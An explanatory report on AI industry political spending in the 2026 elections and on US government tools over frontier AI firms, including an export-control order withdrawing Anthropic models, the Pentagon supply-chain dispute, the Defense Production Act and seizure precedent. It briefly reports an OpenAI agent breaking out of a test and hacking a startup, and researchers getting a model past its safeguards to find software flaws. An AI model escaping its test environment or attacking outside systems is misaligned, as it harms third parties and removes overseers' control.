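| Who has a prior claim | Suppliers, landlords and lenders | Usually nobody, apart from the tax authorities and any bank that has lent against the shares |
| Who could stop a political gift | Directors, or shareholders through a lawsuit | Almost nobody, if the gift is legal |
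| How fast it could move | Days to weeks | A day for cash; longer if the founder has to sell shares |

Amazon has promised suppliers $254 billion, so it can't spend that money on campaign ads. Andreessen could write a $25 million check without asking a supplier, a lender or a board. His check is more useful for buying political influence than a data center that costs a thousand times as much.

The richest founders could give far more than anyone gave in 2026. Meta paid dividends of $2.10 a share in 2025, and at that rate Mark Zuckerberg's Class B shares bring in around $700 million a year before tax, nearly nine times what all the AI super PACs spent on congressional races. Elon Musk gave about $290 million in the 2024 elections, mostly to help elect Trump, before he joined the administration.

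Voters don't necessarily make the legal distinction between a company's money and a founder's. Brockman gives in a "personal capacity", but politicians and reporters still connect the gifts to OpenAI, so the publicity can hurt the company even if it didn't approve the spending.

### What the money achieved

The most expensive contest was the June Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district, in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against Alex Bores, a state legislator who co-wrote the RAISE Act, New York's AI safety law. Public First's Democratic arm spent $15 million supporting him. Fortune (2026) puts total pro-safety spending in support of Bores at $19 million.

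Bores lost to Micah Lasher, whom neither network had backed. Leading the Future had spent money to defeat Bores, but Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety. On election night he told the two AI companies that he wouldn't take direction from either of them. If the aim was to keep supporters of AI regulation out of Congress, $8 million achieved very little. It may still have discouraged other legislators from writing a bill like Bores's, though there is no good way to measure that.

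Leading the Future spent about $5 million supporting Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, more than it spent on any other competitive general election. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won 51.1 percent to 46.7 percent. On the same day, voters rejected data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Graham might have lost anyway in a good year for Democrats, but the money gave Andrews a line of attack.

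The clearest success for technology money was in a much less prominent race. In April, internal polls showed Ada Briceño, a labor leader, well ahead of Mark Pulido, a city councilmember, among the Democrats running for California's 67th Assembly district. Outside groups then spent $9.2 million attacking her and promoting him. Most of it came from Airbnb, Meta, Google and the cryptocurrency billionaire Chris Larsen, according to *Voters rebuked Elon Musk, but not California billionaires’ spending in down-ballot races* (Wolffe, 2026). Pulido's own campaign spent $600,000. Briceño was eliminated in the primary, and Pulido went on to win the seat in November. Briceño is sure the money beat her. She isn't neutral, but her explanation is plausible, because the outside groups spent 15 times as much as Pulido's campaign in a race most voters knew little about.

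### Does campaign money change results?

By July, 25 of the 28 candidates Leading the Future had supported had won their primaries, according to a CNBC report reposted by Rep. Ted Lieu's office. Success rates like this overstate the power of political money, because donors often back candidates who would win anyway, partly to earn their goodwill.

*How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) reports that Fairshake, the cryptocurrency network that Leading the Future copied, won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favorite but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. In 2024 Fairshake spent heavily against Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio and claimed credit when he lost. In 2026 the industry spent $64 million to keep him from returning to the Senate, but he won, which was Fairshake's most expensive defeat.

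Researchers mostly agree that money has small effects in big general elections. In a 1994 study, the economist Steven Levitt tried to separate the effect of money from that of candidates' quality by looking at House races in which the same two candidates faced each other more than once. Changes in their spending made very little difference to the vote. In 2018 the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 field experiments on canvassing, mail and other campaign contact. Their best estimate of the persuasive effect in general elections was zero, but they found effects in some primaries and ballot measures, where voters can't simply follow their party.

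That fits the results in South Carolina and California. It also suggests that a donor with limited money should spend it on primaries for safe seats, as the AI networks mostly did. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), using a count from shortly before the vote, reports that they spent $50.7 million on primaries and that only 5 percent of their direct spending went to contested general elections.

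Money can also buy influence without changing an election result. In another experiment, Kalla and Broockman had a political group ask 191 congressional offices for meetings. Senior officials made themselves available three to four times as often when the offices learned that the people attending were donors. A large unspent fund may have a similar effect, because legislators don't want it used against them. Congress passed a law on stablecoins, a type of cryptocurrency, the year after Fairshake's 2024 campaign. Fairshake's defenders and critics both attribute the law to its money, though the president also supported the industry.

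A shortage of cash doesn't explain the AI networks' losses. Leading the Future finished the election with just over $20 million in the bank, so it could have spent far more in South Carolina. It had trouble finding competitive races where its support would help. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

### When AI donors oppose each other

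The New York primary also shows how rivalry can limit the industry's power. People connected with OpenAI and people connected with Anthropic funded opposite sides, and the two networks together spent about $23 million on that one seat, more than a third of their total spending on candidates. The networks also opposed each other in Florida's 25th district, where Leading the Future supported the Democrat, Jared Moskowitz, who won, and Public First supported the Republican, Scott Singer.

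A single founder spending money to win a policy might therefore face a rival with as much free cash. This rivalry does limit a founder's influence, but only in some races and on some issues. Public First had worked in only 14 races by October, against Leading the Future's 50, so most of Leading the Future's candidates faced no opposition from the other AI network. The two networks disagree mainly about safety rules, and a donor who wanted lower taxes or cheaper power for data centers might find rivals on the same side.

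Meta and Google compete for advertisers and AI users but jointly funded California Leads. In California's legislative races, they mainly opposed union-backed candidates, who had much less to spend. At least nine business-backed Democrats won seats, mostly in safe Democratic districts (KQED's *Across California, Big Tech Spending Led to Election Wins*). The winners will vote on the state's next AI and data center bills.

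## What governments can order, block or take

Political money can help a firm shape new laws, but officials can use existing laws against that firm. In 2026 the US government tried several such laws against Anthropic. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner 2026), an analysis for the legal website Lawfare, calls the result a de facto licensing system for AI models. The administration has kept the rules secret, so it is unclear which models they cover.

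President Trump's executive order of June 2 proposed that developers voluntarily give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release, and stated that it created no licensing requirement. But ten days later, the Commerce Department forced two models off the market.

### The order of June 12

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. They share one underlying model, but Fable has strong safeguards against misuse. Mythos has fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners working on defensive cybersecurity.

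On Friday, June 12, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., and because Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, it switched off both models for everyone that evening.

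The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had got Fable to find software flaws despite its safeguards. Amazon is a shareholder, supplier and competitor of Anthropic. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the flaws were minor and that other companies' public models could find them too.

The letter was an "is informed" notice, which the Commerce Department uses to tell one company, confidentially and with immediate effect, that it needs a license to export something. The department had used such notices to block sales of advanced chips to China. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), it had never before used export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

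If a company releases controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States, the law can treat this as an export to that person's home country. But a Fable user only sends a question over the internet and gets an answer. The model's weights stay on servers that Anthropic controls. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that calling this access a release is "a considerable stretch", because the department has long treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. One provision cited in the letter concerns military intelligence users from a few countries, including Russia and China, but the order covered all foreigners.

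The government could reply that access does give technology away, because a rival can ask a model huge numbers of questions and train its own model on the answers. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, adds that an answer that helps someone build a cyberweapon might itself count as controlled technology. He finds the legal basis plausible but untested. The company Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on June 23, and the Commerce Department withdrew the order a week later.

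Anthropic obeyed the order, objected in public and negotiated. It trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99 percent of cases, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The government let some American organizations use Mythos again on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable returned the next day. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to new models, staff to work beside its evaluators, and "a significant compute allocation" for testing and research. The 19-day dispute thus gave the government a vague claim on some of Anthropic's chips.

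Anthropic kept its weights, cash, rented chips and other models throughout. American citizens and permanent residents on its staff could apparently keep using Fable and Mythos. American insiders secretly running AI agents for their own ends would have lost nothing, and might have had more chips available. The order quickly took a product from customers, but it would do almost nothing about misuse inside the company.

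It did affect other developers. On June 26, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners. Officials cleared a broad launch on July 8, according to an Axios report cited in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. By mid-July the administration was deciding which companies could use the newest models, according to CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). A White House official denied that the government approves releases. OpenAI may have thought the request was reasonable, but it had also just seen what happened to Anthropic.

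Just Security, a legal and policy journal, argues that courts would immediately frustrate a permit system with no plausible basis in statute. But courts can act only if someone sues, and a developer that wants its next model cleared quickly has good reason not to sue.

### The Pentagon dispute

The government had clashed with Anthropic earlier in the year over how the military could use Claude. US defense and intelligence agencies have used the model since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon signed an agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million over two years. That autumn the Pentagon asked for the right to put Claude to "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*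 (2026).

On February 24, 2026, Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" to Anthropic's leaders and gave them three days to agree. If they did not, he would designate the company a supply chain risk and bar it from working with federal agencies or anyone affiliated with the Pentagon, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly replied that the company could not "in good conscience" accept.

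On February 27, about an hour before the deadline, Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology but gave the Pentagon and similar users six months to phase it out. Hegseth then banned defense contractors from doing any business with the company. No American company had previously received a supply chain risk designation, according to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026).

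The $200 million Pentagon contract was small for Anthropic, which took in that much revenue about every 26 hours in the third quarter. The ban on contractors was far more dangerous because Amazon, Google and Microsoft are all defense contractors. Taken literally, the ban would have stopped them from renting computers to Anthropic, which owns almost none.

The Pentagon had relied on two statutes, and Anthropic had to challenge its use of each in a separate court. A California judge had already blocked the wider ban by April, when the federal appeals court in Washington refused to pause one designation. According to MeriTalk, a government technology news site, the appeals court weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the military's choice of AI suppliers during a war.

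In August that judge, Rita Lin, ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticizing it. The Pentagon had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. It had also kept negotiating with Anthropic after the ban, and Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act implied that the company was essential to national security. Lin accepted that the Pentagon may choose its own suppliers.

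On September 25, however, the appeals court upheld the other designation by two votes to one, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The ruling supports restrictions on the military's own use of Claude and on contractors' use of it for Pentagon work, but does not cover contractors' other dealings with Anthropic. CCIA, a technology trade association, complains in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widens what can count as a supply chain risk and leaves contractors uncertain.

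Anthropic could therefore refuse the Pentagon in February and still complete the largest share sale on record in November. But it had needed a court to protect its access to computers. A company with less cash might have given in during the first week.

### What the Defense Production Act allows

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the US president issue priority orders. A company that receives one must accept a contract that the president considers necessary for national defense and fill it before its other orders. Congress has to renew most of the act periodically. In 2020 Trump used the act to make General Motors give priority to ventilators, and the government paid the company $489 million for 30,000 of them.

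The president can also allocate materials, services and facilities. To control how a scarce material reaches the civilian market, he must first find that it is essential to defense and that the government cannot otherwise meet its needs without serious disruption. Other parts of the act let the government lend to manufacturers, buy in advance and demand information from companies. A willful violation carries a fine of up to $10,000 and up to a year in prison.

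A priority order for computing would take precedence over many of the contracts that now tie up AI firms' capacity. Suppose the Pentagon ordered a quarter of Oracle's computing at Abilene. Oracle would have to serve the Pentagon first, at Oracle's usual prices. OpenAI would lose that capacity and probably could not collect damages, because the act protects a company that breaks other contracts to comply. Oracle's lenders would have little reason to object as long as the Pentagon paid.

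The act is much less suited to changing what a company makes. A company may generally reject a priority order for something it does not supply, and Anthropic could have argued that it did not supply a Claude without restrictions. The Pentagon could have replied that it wanted the same model on different terms. The two restrictions existed only in the contract, and Anthropic could neither enforce them technically nor see how the military used Claude. An order to retrain Claude to refuse less would be harder to defend, because it would demand a new product. Hegseth never issued an order, so no court has ruled on these questions.

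### Seizure and the steel mills of 1952

The Supreme Court set the main limit on outright seizure in *Youngstown Sheet and Tube v. Sawyer*. In April 1952, with American troops fighting in Korea and a steel strike hours away, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills. Company managers kept running the mills, but on the government's behalf.

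The companies sued, and on June 2 the court ruled against Truman by six votes to three. Justice Hugo Black wrote that a president's power to act must come from a statute or the Constitution, and that neither allowed this seizure. In 1947, Congress had considered giving presidents such a power and decided against it.

Later courts have relied more on Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion. He thought a president's power was strongest when Congress had authorized an action, uncertain when Congress had been silent, and weakest when the president acted against Congress's wishes. The June 2026 export order cited a statute, which would place it in the strongest group if the statute authorized it. If Trump had sent troops to occupy Anthropic's data centers without a statute authorizing it, he would have been in roughly Truman's position.

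The Defense Production Act originally included a power to take property, but Congress let it lapse in 1953. A 1948 law still allows the president to take over a company's plant if the company refuses certain mandatory orders from the armed forces. The law covers "articles or materials", which may well not include an AI service.

| Tool | What the government gets | Main limits | Speed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
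| Export-control letter | Withdrawal of a model from foreigners, and in practice from everyone | May not cover remote use | Hours |
| Supply chain designation | A ban on using the firm's products in Pentagon work | Courts; no retaliation for speech | Days |
| Priority order | First call on what the firm already sells | The government must pay; the firm can reject some orders | Weeks, or hours in an emergency |
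| Seizure | Buildings and chips | A statute and fair compensation | A day to occupy a site; longer to use it |

Truman held the mills for eight weeks before the court made him give them back. By the earlier estimates for Abilene's chips, running the whole campus for eight weeks would supply between 260,000 and 1.3 million working years of AI agents' time. A court could return the buildings afterward but could not undo the work the agents had done. However, officials would need a model and people who know how to run it, and they cannot force a company's staff to keep working.

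The Constitution also requires fair payment for property the government takes. The Abilene data center, at $31 billion to $55 billion, would cost less than 1 percent of a year's federal spending. Buying all of Anthropic at its value of about $1.75 trillion at the close of its first day of trading would take a third of a year's federal revenue, and the company would lose much of its value if its researchers left. Governments can also buy a stake by agreement, as the United States did in 2025 with about 10 percent of the chipmaker Intel.

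### What a new law would change

*Youngstown* limits what presidents can do alone, but Congress can still authorize a takeover. In December 1917, President Wilson took control of the railroads under a 1916 law, and the government ran them for more than two years. Congress went further after the Second World War, making the government the owner of nearly all facilities that produced material for nuclear bombs.

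For AI, smaller changes would matter sooner. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners' remote use of controlled American technology. If it became law, it would largely remove the strongest objection to the June order. In July a Democrat and a Republican in the House introduced an AI Kill Switch Act after an OpenAI agent broke out of a test and hacked a startup, according to DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026).

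The Center for American Progress wants Congress to let the president restrict a model temporarily, with public disclosure, court review and a possible congressional override. Amodei has also called for a power to block dangerous models, with protection against political favoritism. Under such laws, the government would still have to respect free speech and due process, and pay for any property it took.

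### China's hold over its own firms

Chinese officials face fewer of these obstacles. In November 2020 they halted the share listing of the payments company Ant Group two days before trading was due to begin. Its founder, Jack Ma, had criticized financial regulators days earlier. The listing, worth about $34 billion, would have been the largest in history. In the United States, Anthropic went public while it was still in a dispute with the Pentagon, and after a judge had found that the government had retaliated against it.

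The Chinese state also has quieter ways to influence companies. It has taken 1 percent stakes in subsidiaries of large internet companies, including a ByteDance unit where the stake came with a seat on the three-person board. Since 2023, companies have had to register public chatbots and similar services with the authorities, often after a security review. Chinese founders cannot contest political decisions in an independent court.

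Even so, Beijing needs these companies. Its crackdown wiped out a lot of market value and discouraged investment. Officials later eased it as growth slowed, and in February 2025 Xi Jinping invited Ma to a meeting meant to reassure private business.

### What governments need from the firms

The US government also depended on Anthropic. Trump gave the Pentagon six months to stop using Claude, and in August officials were still discussing work on Mythos with the company they had called a risk. The government depends even more on cloud providers. In 2022 the Pentagon awarded its main cloud contract, worth up to $9 billion, to Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. It could punish one of them by buying from the other three, but it could not drop all four at once.

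Economic growth and lobbying also protect the firms. Rozenshtein thought officials wanted a quick end to the June freeze because a long one could shake confidence in the whole American AI industry. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that such controls could slow American innovation and help Chinese competitors.

Smaller states depend on frontier AI firms but lack most of the powers to control them. When Washington sent its letter on June 12, companies and ministries in allied countries also lost Fable, and their governments could not keep it running. Canada's government spends more than twice as much each year as Meta invests, but when Canada passed a law in 2023 that would have made Meta pay publishers for news, Meta blocked news on Facebook and Instagram there. A country can tax or fine such a company and seize its local servers, but it cannot make the company provide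 a service.

### Does state control prevent misuse or move it?

People who favor strong state powers can point out that few besides governments could stop a determined chief executive in time. Shareholders and lenders mostly watch the finances and might never learn what the chips were being used for. Supporters of the Pentagon's position can also argue on democratic grounds that a company able to forbid an elected government a lawful use of its software has power that voters never gave it. Amodei himself accepted that the military makes military decisions.

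Others fear that officials, who already command soldiers and police, would misuse the same systems. Forethought's scenarios include coups led by heads of state as well as by AI executives. The restrictions the Pentagon wanted removed covered surveillance of citizens and weapons that act without people. Both could help a leader who no longer wanted to depend on human cooperation. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration secretly giving the Republican Party the newest models before an election and withholding them from the Democrats. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, expects any government choke point to "inevitably become a tool of political power".

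Both fears are reasonable, but they concern different powers, and commanding a model's use gives an official much more than switching it off. The June order mostly switched something off, while Hegseth's threat would have given the Pentagon a model on the Pentagon's terms. The distinction is less clear when officials block a model for most people and choose who may still have it, as they did with Mythos in late June.

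It then matters a lot whether anyone can check the officials' reasons. Because Anthropic sued the Pentagon, Judge Lin could compare the government's stated reasons with what its officials had written at the time. Nobody outside the administration and OpenAI can make that comparison for the 12 days before officials cleared GPT-5.6.
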